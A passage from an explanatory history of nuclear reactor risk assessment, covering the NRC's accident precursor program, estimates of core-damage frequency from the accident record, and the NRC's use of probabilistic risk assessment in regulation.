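The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reassessed the study and gave operators much more credit for recovering from failures. The original study had given a failure a weight of 1 if the crew could not fix it in time, 0.5 if they could fix it at the equipment, and 0.1 if they could easily fix it from the control room. According to the ACRS minutes, INPO changed some of the 1s to 0.5, 0.1 or even 0.01.

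Changes like these can greatly reduce a CCDP. If an accident path contains two failures and each weight drops from 1 to 0.1, the path's estimated probability falls by a factor of 100. For auxiliary feedwater, the estimated failure probability is 1 × 10^-3 with no allowance for recovery, 4 × 10^-4 with the first study's weights, and 2.7 × 10^-4 with the 1984 weights.

The utilities had an interest in a low result, but they knew their plants better than the analysts. They complained that the standard event trees left out equipment at particular plants that would have made some events less serious. The precursor team accepted part of this criticism. For the 1980 and 1981 events, it sent drafts to the utilities concerned, received replies from more than 80% of them, and used more information about individual plants.

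But credit for recovery could not reduce the first estimate below 2.3 × 10^-3 per reactor-year. Three Mile Island contributes that much by itself as long as it counts as one accident, whatever weights the analysts give the other events.

### Does the sum count risks twice?

Statisticians and NRC staff raised a different objection, which concerned the sum itself. Suppose that 100 initiating events occur, that one safeguard stands between each of them and core damage, and that the safeguard fails twice. There have been two accidents. An analyst using the precursor method gives a CCDP of 1 to each of them. The analyst then estimates from the same record that the safeguard fails 2% of the time, and gives a CCDP of 0.02 to each of the 98 events in which it worked. The sum is

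2 × 1 + 98 × 0.02 = 3.96

or almost twice the number of accidents. The two failures have entered the calculation once as events and again as a failure rate.

Cottrell and colleagues described this problem and accepted that their estimate was biased. They calculated that the overcounting could reach a factor of two for a single safeguard. The overcounting is smaller if the initiating event and the failure have a common cause, because the safeguard is then more likely to fail in such events than in tests. If core damage requires two independent safeguards to fail, the two factors multiply, and the estimate could be four times too high. Minarick told the advisory committee that the first study's 4.5 × 10^-3 might be three times too high because of how the analysts had treated failures that depended on one another.

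Counting Three Mile Island as 1 raises the same difficulty. If 100 precursors each have a 1% chance of becoming an accident, on average one of them will. Counting the accidents then gives 1, and so does adding up the probabilities for all 100 events. But scoring the accident as 1 and adding 0.01 for each of the other 99 events gives 1.99. An NRC staff member told the committee that this had biased the study's estimate and that the analysts should have calculated a probability for Three Mile Island as they did for the other events. The staff member also suggested separating the events into two groups to avoid the overcounting.

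The study's defenders replied that people expected too much of the estimate. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center, said that many readers had mistaken an estimate of past risk for a forecast. He thought its use was to check the figures that the NRC and the industry were calculating with PRA.

Other errors made the estimate too low. The analysts had missed some precursors, and plants did not have to report every loss of feedwater, so the team had to add an estimate for these. Large pipe breaks had never occurred, so they contributed nothing to the sum. When two safeguards had both worked, the analysts multiplied their failure probabilities as if the failures were independent, even though the same badly trained crew might have maintained both.

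By the 1990s statisticians had proposed several alternatives to the simple sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared the sum with three of them using events from 1990 to 1993. The paper noted that the comparison could show only how much the methods differed. Nobody knew the true frequency, so the evidence that the sum was too high remained theoretical.

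The theoretical argument is sound, but overcounting by a factor of two to four is small compared with the other uncertainties. For example, the two estimates for the Browns Ferry fire differ by a factor of 120.

### The fall after Three Mile Island

For 1980 and 1981, Cottrell and colleagues went through more than 8,400 reports and found 58 precursors, about as many per reactor-year as before but less serious. The estimated core-damage frequency was 1.6 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, compared with a revised figure of 2.3 × 10^-3 for 1969 to 1979. A three-member review team that included Rasmussen broadly agreed with the work.

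The new estimate was about one-fourteenth of the old one and only about three times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. Some of the drop probably reflected real improvement. Pressurized water reactors had fewer failures in almost all categories than expected from their earlier record, though boiling water reactors did not follow the same pattern.

Two years is a short period, however, and the result depended heavily on no other very serious event occurring. The worst precursor of the period occurred at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where oyster shells built up in a heat exchanger and the reactor lost its normal means of removing decay heat. Its CCDP was 6.7 × 10^-3. A fire like the one at Browns Ferry, with a CCDP of 0.4, would have added about 15 times as much to the total as all 58 precursors combined. Cottrell and colleagues wanted readers to treat the drop only as a sign of a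 downward trend.

### Why long trends are hard to read

Precursor counts since 1969 are not directly comparable from year to year, because the analysts kept changing what they counted and how they calculated it. For example, they identified 63 precursors in the 1987 report and 32 in 1988. Nearly all of the drop came from a new threshold of 10^-6, which would have excluded 30 of the 1987 events and left 33.

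The models changed even more. At first the analysts used one set of event trees for all pressurized water reactors and another for all boiling water reactors. By the 1985 report they had divided the plants into seven classes, and for the 1994 events they used 75 plant-specific models. They also began to include backup equipment that earlier analysts had ignored. From 1984 a new rule required a detailed report on every automatic reactor shutdown, which gave the analysts more candidate events. They had skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to save time, and when they returned to them in the 1990s, they used the methods of 1993.

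The program left some potentially serious events out of its count. In 1990 it identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 events as impractical to analyze or too poorly described. For these reasons, Sattison advised against inferring overall risk trends from the program's reports.

The NRC is more willing to draw conclusions. It found a statistically significant fall in precursors from 1969 to 2023 and thinks plant safety has improved a great deal, though it advises against relying on the precursor data alone. It also acknowledges two distortions in the early record. Analysts in the 1970s and 1980s usually screened out events in which one of several redundant parts failed. Some of these events later turned out to be serious enough to count, so there were probably more precursors than the analysts recorded. Until 1992, they also used simplified calculations that may have made some events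 look worse than they were.

The most serious events give a clearer picture, because hardly any screening rule would have excluded them. Here are the significant precursors on the NRC's list, leaving out Three Mile Island:

| Period | Significant precursors |
|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 |
| 2010–2023 | 0 |

Even if the early calculations overstated the severity of every event tenfold, 13 events from 1969 to 1979 would still reach 10^-3, compared with 16 in the following 44 years, when the fleet was much larger. The decline in severe precursors is therefore hard to doubt, although nobody can convert it into a reliable curve of core-damage frequency.

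### Davis-Besse again

The last event in the table took place at Davis-Besse, which appears on the list seven times. In February 2002 the plant reported cracks in the nozzles through which the control-rod drives enter the top of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had corroded the vessel's steel head. The NRC estimated that the event had a 6 × 10^-3 chance of leading to core damage, or about one in 170. An average plant would take 120 years to accumulate the same risk, according to the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

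Besides the corrosion, the plant had two other faults. Debris might have clogged the sump at the bottom of the containment, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have deteriorated when they drew water from it. All three faults affected the same accident sequence. If the corroded head had given way, the reactor would have lost water through the hole, and the plant would eventually have had to recirculate water from the sump through those pumps.

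NRC staff found these conditions on different dates and had to analyze them together. They check for such overlaps in other events, but normally look back no more than a year. Plants also don't usually have to report the failure of only one of several redundant parts, so the staff can miss some combinations.

### The program since 2020

The NRC's contractor at Idaho National Laboratory now does the first screening and rejects about 85% of event reports. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), the laboratory was then reviewing 300 to 400 reports a year in full. By 2024 it was reviewing 100 to 200. Comparisons of precursor counts across those years have to allow for the smaller number of reports.

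Since 2018 analysts have included the risk from earthquakes whenever they assess broken equipment, and since 2020 they have also included high winds. As a result, some events that would once have fallen below the threshold can now exceed it. Most of the models still do not cover fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts judge those risks separately. The program excludes security reports, so it does not measure the risk of sabotage, which the Reactor Safety Study also omitted.

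In 2024 the NRC began sending every preliminary precursor analysis to the plant's owner for a 30-day review, which it had previously done only for events of 10^-4 or more. Owners can correct mistakes about their equipment, but as INPO's recalculation showed, they may also press for more generous assumptions about recovery. The NRC asks them to support these claims with documents and gives no credit for equipment or procedures that were not in place when the event happened.

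The program was still running in 2025 with the same thresholds. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, updated that July, lists annual reports up to 2024 and links to a public database of every precursor since 1969.

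## Do the calculated frequencies match the accidents that have happened?

The precursor program estimates how close American plants have come to disaster. Since Three Mile Island there have also been two real disasters elsewhere. In April 1986 reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and released about 30% of its radioactive material, according to Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, and three reactors melted down. One can divide the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years and compare the result with the other two kinds of estimate:

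| Method | What it covers | Core-damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Plant calculations | American plants, average around 2005 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| Precursors | American plants since 1980 | 6 × 10^-5 |
| Accidents | All power reactors since the 1950s | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^-4 |

The plant figure is the industry's own, quoted in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012). The precursor estimate comes from *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018). For a fleet of 400 reactors, a frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year means a major accident every 25 years, and 10^-6 means one every 2,500 (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*). The top and bottom rows differ by roughly a factor of ten, but the rows cover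 different reactors in different periods, so the gap does not by itself prove the calculations wrong.

### From accidents to a frequency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps statistics on the world's reactors, had counted 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, according to Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. The German safety organization GRS reports that 415 reactors are now in operation. If between 390 and 440 have run each year since 2012, the total by late 2026 is about 21,000. No commercial reactor has suffered core damage since Fukushima. The frequency then depends on which accidents and which years one counts:

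| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Frequency | One in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, Fukushima as three | 5 | 21,000 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 4,200 |
| All, Fukushima as one | 3 | 21,000 | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 7,000 |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 4 | 21,000 | 1.9 × 10^-4 | 5,250 |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 2 | 21,000 | 9.5 × 10^-5 | 10,500 |
| Since 1990, Fukushima as three | 3 | 16,000 | 1.9 × 10^-4 | 5,300 |
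| Since 1990, Fukushima as one | 1 | 16,000 | 6.3 × 10^-5 | 16,000 |

It is useful to count Fukushima both as three meltdowns and as one accident. The average number of ruined cores per reactor-year has to include all three, because all three reactors contributed to the total reactor-years. But a single tsunami caused the three meltdowns, so they are only one piece of evidence about how often such accidents happen.

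People who leave out Chernobyl point to its Soviet design, which lacked a Western-style containment building. Strictly, they should also subtract that design's reactor-years from the total. But subtracting even all of Eastern Europe's roughly 3,000 reactor-years would only raise the rate from 1.9 × 10^-4 to 2.2 × 10^-4 per reactor-year.

These choices change the estimated frequency by a factor of four at most, which is less than the uncertainty due to chance. Three independent accidents in 21,000 reactor-years give a 95% range of 3 × 10^-5 to 4.2 × 10^-4 per reactor-year. The single event since 1990 gives a range of 1.6 × 10^-6 to 3.5 × 10^-4. Counting only recent decades gives a sample of reactors more like today's, but it leaves so little evidence that the top of the range is 220 times the bottom.

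The Reactor Safety Study's figure for American plants, 5 × 10^-5 core melts per reactor-year, fits the record fairly well. Applied to the whole world, it implies about one core melt in 21,000 reactor-years and a 9% chance of three or more. At a frequency of 10^-5, the chance of three or more would be only one in 760. The average for all reactors since the 1950s is therefore very unlikely to be as low as 10^-5, though the best plants today could still be that safe.

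### Why the published studies disagree

The IAEA publishes no list of past core-damage accidents, so researchers have compiled their own. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, worked from lists by the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. They counted Fukushima once and added a 1967 accident in Dumfriesshire, Scotland. Others counted more:

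| Study | Core accidents | Reactor-years | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |
| Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 14,500 | 1,450 |
| Lévêque | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |

The longer lists include experimental reactors and small partial melts. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) object to counting either. At Saint-Laurent in France, 50 kilograms of more than 100 tons of fuel melted in 1969, and one of more than 1,000 fuel channels melted in 1980. At Greifswald in East Germany, some fuel overheated in 1989 but did not melt. It seems right to leave these out when checking a core-damage frequency, which is supposed to predict ruined cores. The longer lists can also make the calculations look worse than they are. In 1990 the NRC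 put the frequency at Surry between 6.8 × 10^-6 and 1.3 × 10^-4. Lévêque's paper places one accident in 1,300 reactor-years within this range, but only because it converts 1.3 × 10^-4 to one in 769 instead of one in 7,700. The three-accident figure of one in 7,000 is much closer to the top of the range.

The definition of an accident changes the answer threefold. Assumptions about whether reactors have become safer change it far more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four models to the same ten accidents, counting Fukushima as one:

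| Assumption | Frequency in 2010 | Frequency in 2011 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant frequency | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 6.7 × 10^-4 | 8% |
| Constant, combined with the NRC's 1990 plant calculations | 4.1 × 10^-4 | 4.4 × 10^-4 | 8% |
| Steady improvement | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 3.3-fold |
| Recent years count most | 4.4 × 10^-5 | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 44-fold |

The estimates for 2011 differ by a factor of 60. The two economists preferred the model that gives more weight to recent years, in which an accident loses about a fifth of its weight every year. Its estimate therefore falls during a quiet period and jumps after the next accident. The economists write in their abstract that Fukushima raised the risk tenfold, although their results give a 44-fold increase. With 433 reactors, a frequency of 2.0 × 10^-3 means a 57% chance of another core melt within a year, which is hard to believe.

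Whether accidents have become less frequent also depends on which ones are counted. If small partial melts count, six of the seven accidents at commercial reactors happened in the first 5,000 of the 21,000 reactor-years. If the frequency had been constant, the chance of so many happening that early would be about 1 in 1,000. If only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count, two of the three happened in those years, and the chance would be about 15%.

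Rose and Sweeting checked whether less serious accidents, which are more numerous, had become rarer. They found no improvement in the Guardian's list of 16 events. In Sovacool's list of about 100 accidents, the rate fell from one per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to one per 250 in 2010, a modest gain while operating experience grew 150-fold. But such lists depend on which accidents became public. The United States accounted for 54 of the accidents on Sovacool's list, about three and a half times as many per reactor-year as other countries. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or only reported more of them.

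They also forecast three core melts in 25 years, with a range from 0.8 to 7.7. Their rate implies about 1.7 melts since the end of 2011, and none has happened. At that rate, the chance of having none is 19%, so the absence of melts does not rule out the forecast. *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) presents their results as support for the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that nuclear power cannot avoid major accidents. But a frequency can't show that, because it doesn't reveal whether anyone could have prevented the accidents.

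Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured accidents by cost. They collected 174 events at nuclear energy facilities of all kinds, each of which had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage. Events costing over $20 million became rarer until after Chernobyl and then leveled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year. The typical accident also became cheaper after 1980, but Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946. For costs above $20 million, they fitted the formula

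P(cost > x) = (20/x)^0.55

where x is in millions of dollars. An accident ten times as costly is only 3.5 times as rare, so the average cost is infinite unless something limits the damage. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) had already compared such data with the Reactor Safety Study's curve, on which very large losses become rare much faster.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculated a 50% chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. Their later paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), used 216 events and changed the period to 60 to 150 years. Both results estimate how often large losses occur, not how often cores are damaged, and an accident can be very expensive without bringing a plant near a meltdown. Both also depend heavily on how one extends the curve through the few worst cases.

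### New reactors and old accidents

Choosing which reactors and years to count means choosing a reference class, the set of cases treated as alike when calculating a rate. This choice matters most for new designs. Areva calculated a core-damage frequency of 7 × 10^-7 for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse calculated 5 × 10^-7 for its AP1000. Raju compared these figures with the accidents on the list of eight and, even after allowing for improvement over time, put the probability that either figure was right at no more than about one in 100 billion.

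However, Raju assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the first commercial plants. Dividing the observed average of 5.2 × 10^-4 by 50 gives about 10^-5, which is still 15 times Areva's figure, so this assumption nearly determined the result. The accidents also happened at reactors of older designs. They show that the average accident frequency of the world's reactors was far above 10^-6, but Areva and Westinghouse had made claims only about their own new models.

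Raju's point about insurance is harder to answer. The Indian operator of the Russian-designed Kudankulam plant put its core-damage frequency at 10^-7 per reactor per year. Indian law capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees, so at that frequency a supplier's average liability would be at most 2,500 rupees a year per reactor. Foreign suppliers still refused to accept even part of the liability. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the cap, but if the 10^-7 figure were right, even a much larger liability would be cheap to insure. Palfrey had noticed a similar contradiction at the AEC in the 1960s.

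### What Fukushima revealed

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had calculated a core-damage frequency of about 10^-6 per reactor-year at full power. The American National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) reports that the calculation covered only failures that began inside the plant, so it excluded earthquakes and floods. Japanese engineers had drawn up guidelines for assessing earthquake risk in 2006 but had none for tsunamis. TEPCO also analyzed each reactor separately and assumed that one without power could draw it from a neighboring reactor.

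In 2011 the earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power supply, and the tsunami flooded the backup equipment, including at neighboring reactors. Raju writes that the tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators. If each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of losing 12 would have been about 10^-11. This was a common-cause failure, a problem already known, but it affected the whole site. The plant had no outside power for 11 days, according to Lévêque, whereas safety assessments generally assumed that it would return within 24 hours.

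TEPCO had also underestimated the wave. In the 1960s the designers set the seawall at six meters by doubling the height of a three-meter wave from the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The 2011 wave was more than ten meters high. Waves of over eight meters had struck this coast before, and stones mark how far inland they reached. Some of those stones are more than 400 years old.

According to Lévêque, the risk analyst Woody Epstein estimated that a strong earthquake followed by a wave of over eight meters would strike the plant about once in 1,200 years. Epstein put the resulting frequency of a core melt at about 10^-4 a year, which is 100 times TEPCO's total from all the causes it had included. Lewis's panel had regarded an omission as significant even if it only doubled the total. Epstein made the estimate after the accident, when the hazard was known, but much of the historical evidence predated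 it.

Risk assessments outside Japan also left out such hazards. In 2014 only a few American plants had assessments that included external floods. By 2018 the assessment of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland had more than 200 initiating events, including tornadoes and a solar storm, but analysts still can't prove that such a list is complete.

### Can any accident count against the estimates?

TEPCO's figure had never included tsunamis, so Fukushima did not strictly contradict it. The sociologist John Downer objects to this kind of defense in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), arguing that after each accident experts find a reason why it has no bearing on present reactors, such as a foreign design, an incompetent operator or a fault that engineers have since fixed. If they can always do this, no accident will ever count against the estimates.

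The industry's statements give the charge some support. In January 2011 the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, dismissed Chernobyl as a guide to Western plants and wrote that even a severe core melt with a breached containment could not cause a major radiological disaster at "any Western reactor design". Two months later Fukushima's American-type reactors melted down. Raju reports that the association first defended the claim, then conceded that it "did not apply to all" such designs.

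The reply to Downer is that engineers do change reactors after accidents. After Three Mile Island, American plants got new emergency instructions, full simulators of their own control rooms, and individual risk assessments. Since Fukushima, designers have worked on ways to remove decay heat for long periods without electric power. According to Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, some experts conclude from such changes that nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate, because each accident happens at a plant slightly unlike the last. The three researchers answer that insurers still find stable patterns, even though their customers also learn from accidents.

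The reply is sound for the cause that engineers have fixed. A higher seawall makes another flood less likely to melt a core. But Fukushima also showed that analysts could leave out a cause 100 times larger than everything they had counted, and a seawall doesn't make such omissions less likely. An accident that is poor evidence about the hazards of present reactors can still be good evidence about how well analysts calculate those hazards.

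One way to meet Downer's objection is to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence against the calculated frequencies. If the average core-damage frequency for the 415 reactors now running is 10^-5 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core-damage accident among them in the next ten years is about 4%. An accident in that time, whatever its cause, would be strong evidence that the average is higher.

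### What near misses can test

Accidents are too rare to test calculated frequencies for a single country and period, but precursors are common enough. American plants ran for 3,440 reactor-years between 1980 and the 2018 study by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues without another core-damage accident. By the 3/T rule, this record shows only that the frequency was probably below 9 × 10^-4 per reactor-year. The team used precursors to estimate a frequency of 4 to 8 × 10^-5 and found a large fall after Three Mile Island. They considered this good support for calculated frequencies below 10^-4 at American plants.

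Precursors can also show whether analysts have overlooked possible accidents. About 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences that were missing from the NRC's plant models. A record of core-damage accidents could not have revealed these omissions, because none of these events damaged a core.

But analysts estimate how close each precursor came to core damage with the same kind of event trees that they are trying to check, so the two methods can share a mistake. Analysts also disagree about individual events. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2017) compared the industry's and the NRC's risk estimates for ten serious rule violations since 2000. The industry's estimates averaged 13% of the NRC's and were never more than half. Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, and choosing cases that the NRC had rated as serious tends to exaggerate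 the gap.

Near misses also give little warning of rare natural disasters. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimated 1.4 × 10^-4 from precursors for Japan, South Korea and India together, about the same as for Western Europe, when they left out the events of March 2011. Those events added 12 × 10^-4, nearly nine times as much. The estimates outside the United States are rough, because the team had to convert them from international severity ratings. The March 2011 tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, about ten kilometers south of Fukushima Daiichi, but one of its four outside power lines survived and its operators prevented core damage.

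### How low a frequency can anyone check?

Five decades after the Reactor Safety Study, the accident record can be used to check a core-damage frequency of around 10^-4 per reactor-year to within a factor of about five, but only as a worldwide average over the whole history of nuclear power. The best check on the American industry's calculated 2 × 10^-5 is the precursor estimate, which is three times higher and partly depends on the same models. Accident data cannot resolve this difference soon, because by the 3/T rule today's world fleet would have to run for about 360 years without core damage to show that its average was below 2 × 10^-5.

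Testing a frequency of 10^-6 per reactor-year against operating experience would take more than 7,000 years. TEPCO's figure was about that low, and the figures for the EPR and the AP1000 are lower still. These figures rest on calculation alone, and they can be even roughly right only if any cause the analysts missed contributes less than one accident per million reactor-years.

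## When do regulators trust the numbers enough to decide by them?

American regulators use calculated changes in core-damage frequency of about 10^-6 per reactor-year when they decide what a plant's owner may alter, although no operating record can confirm a frequency that low. They can do this because they rely on the numbers less than many readers of the Reactor Safety Study did. They weigh the calculation alongside other arguments, and the older engineering rules still apply whatever its result.

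### What kind of probability is it?

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition of risk that the nuclear industry and the NRC came to use. On this definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s has a probability p and a level of damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

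R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it gives the same risk for a yearly accident that kills one person as for an accident that kills 1,000 people once every 1,000 years.

They also distinguished two ideas that are both called probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as how often core damage would happen if the same plant ran for millions of years. A probability is a degree of belief. To give it a scale, they imagined drawing from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means being as confident of something as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. This applies even to an event that can happen only once.

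A core-damage frequency involves both ideas. Nobody knows a plant's true frequency, so analysts assign probabilities to its possible values, which Kaplan and Garrick called the "probability of frequency" approach. In 1990, the NRC's analysts were 90% confident that the frequency at Surry was between 6.8 × 10^-6 and 1.3 × 10^-4. The 90% describes what the analysts knew, and it could change without any change at the plant. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of a man who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would say that reaching in is safe, and anyone who knew about the snake would disagree.

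Kaplan and Garrick argued that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." They were answering a common objection, that nobody can calculate the probability of an accident with so little data. Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who had defended the view of probability as degree of belief since the 1970s, gave a similar answer in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He pointed out that engineers design these systems to fail rarely, so there will never be many failures to count. The uncertainty exists whether or not anyone does the analysis, and analysts have to combine past experience with expert judgment.

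Events can still show that a degree of belief was badly mistaken. Some early studies put the chance of losing a space shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights, while a later risk assessment put it between one in 230 and one in 76. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had been one in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. It would have been about 9% at one in 230 and 44% at one in 76.

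Kaplan and Garrick also claimed that two rational people with identical evidence must assign the same probabilities. That is true only if the two people held the same beliefs before they saw the evidence, and for rare accidents those earlier beliefs can matter more than the evidence. For example, Kaplan and Garrick answered the complaint that no list of scenarios is complete by adding a single category for all the scenarios nobody had thought of. They proposed to estimate its frequency with Bayes' rule from the fact that no such accident had happened yet.

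Take the 3,440 reactor-years that American plants ran after 1980 without core damage. An analyst who starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely ends with an average estimate of 1/3,440, or 2.9 × 10^-4. That is about 15 times the industry's calculated figure for all causes together. Another analyst starts out believing that unlisted accidents are rare, with an exponential distribution that averages 10^-5. This analyst ends with

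1 / (100,000 + 3,440) ≈ 9.7 × 10^-6

and has hardly learned anything. The operating record cannot settle which of them is right.

Once an unlisted accident happens, analysts add it to the list, so no accidents remain counted against the "unlisted" line, however often analysts are surprised. Fires became a standard part of risk assessments after Browns Ferry, and Japanese engineers wrote guidelines for tsunamis after Fukushima. How often analysts have had to make such additions would be better evidence of how much is still missing.

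### Asking the experts

The NRC's successor to the Reactor Safety Study was *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150. It covered five plants: Surry and Peach Bottom again, along with Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, and Zion. Many of its questions were about what happens after the core starts to melt, such as how much hydrogen forms and whether the containment holds. Hardly any data existed on these, so the analysts used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists.

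Reviewers criticized how the first draft, in 1987, gathered expert opinion. For the second draft, in 1989, the analysts recruited panels from laboratories, universities and industry and trained the members to express their beliefs as probabilities. The experts studied each question and discussed it together, then each answered in a private interview. The analysts averaged the answers with equal weights.

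They averaged the experts' full probability distributions instead of their best guesses, which kept disagreements visible. If one expert thinks a containment will almost certainly fail and another thinks it will almost certainly hold, the combined distribution has two peaks. Rasmussen's team had replaced a similar disagreement about control rods with a single number in the middle.

For core damage at Surry from causes inside the plant, the uncertainty stated in NUREG-1150 was slightly smaller than in the 1975 study. The top of the range was 19 times the bottom, while the 1975 study's factor of 5 either way implies a ratio of 25. Uncertainty was much greater for core damage from earthquakes. NUREG-1150 gave results using two rival estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur, one from Livermore and one from the industry's research institute, EPRI. With Livermore's estimates, the top of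 the range for Surry was about 1,000 times the bottom.

A nine-member committee under Herbert Kouts reviewed the second draft. James Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that both this committee and one from the American Nuclear Society wanted the final version published as soon as possible (Taylor 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*). Meanwhile, Zion's owner had agreed to changes that would make some important accident sequences rarer, so the staff had to revise that plant's results before publication.

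The two endorsements were not independent, because Leo LeSage of Argonne National Laboratory chaired the Society's committee and sat on Kouts's. Kouts's committee included Rasmussen, Apostolakis, an EPRI executive, and experts from Germany, Sweden and Britain, but nobody from a group critical of nuclear power. Its members thought the method's most important use was to find a particular plant's weaknesses and estimate how much a repair would help. They noted that Sweden and Germany had changed plant designs in response to such studies while the Americans were still arguing about the 1975 study.

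### From safety goals to limits

In August 1986 the NRC's commissioners had said how safe they wanted plants to be. Living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of accidental death, or to the risk of dying of cancer. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the first goal comes to

0.001 × (5 × 10^-4) = 5 × 10^-7 per year

or one in two million. The same calculation for cancer, which killed about one in 500, gives 2 × 10^-6.

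To check a plant against these goals directly, analysts would have to follow each release through the weather and the population, which are among the least certain steps. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes. One is a core-damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year. The other is a frequency of 10^-5 for large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave. At that frequency, the plant meets the first goal as long as a neighbor's chance of being killed by such a release is below 5%, since 10^-5 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^-7. (The worldwide accident record is above the limit for core damage.)

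A 1995 NRC policy statement called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed, but as a complement to the existing rules. The commissioners hoped PRA would justify removing unnecessary requirements as well as adding new ones. Apostolakis observed that an industry usually distrusts risk assessment at first, then acts on the dangers it reveals, and only later accepts its evidence that some precautions are unnecessary. American nuclear regulation took about 25 years to reach the last stage, which Apostolakis dated from 1998, when the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 for plant owners who want to change what their license requires.

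The current version is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The owner has to show that the change complies with the regulations or comes with a request for an exemption, preserves the plant's successive safeguards and safety margins, and adds little or no risk. The owner must also monitor the effects afterwards. Only the condition about risk has numerical limits:

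| Calculated increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Below 10^-6 | Considers the change, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Considers it only if the total is probably below 10^-4 |
| Above 10^-5 | Normally refuses to consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. The NRC describes all these limits as approximate and examines requests more closely as they approach one. It also tracks the combined effect of successive changes, since many small increases could add up to a large one.

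Owners may combine several changes in one request, but they cannot offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event, such as a broken steam generator tube, with a reduction in risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. This precaution is sensible because earthquake estimates are so uncertain that the calculated reduction might not be real.

The NRC allowed only small increases in risk because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing, even in a mature industry. It had considered a looser rule that would have let plant owners drop any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and not worth its cost.

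### Why the safeguards stay

Defense in depth means using several successive safeguards so that no single failure causes a catastrophe. The NRC counts four layers. Designers build the plant to withstand hazards, and safety systems prevent core damage if something goes wrong. If the core is damaged anyway, the containment holds the radioactive material. Remote sites, shelter and evacuation protect people from whatever escapes. According to the NRC, these layers guard against "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms", which are therefore missing from the risk calculation.

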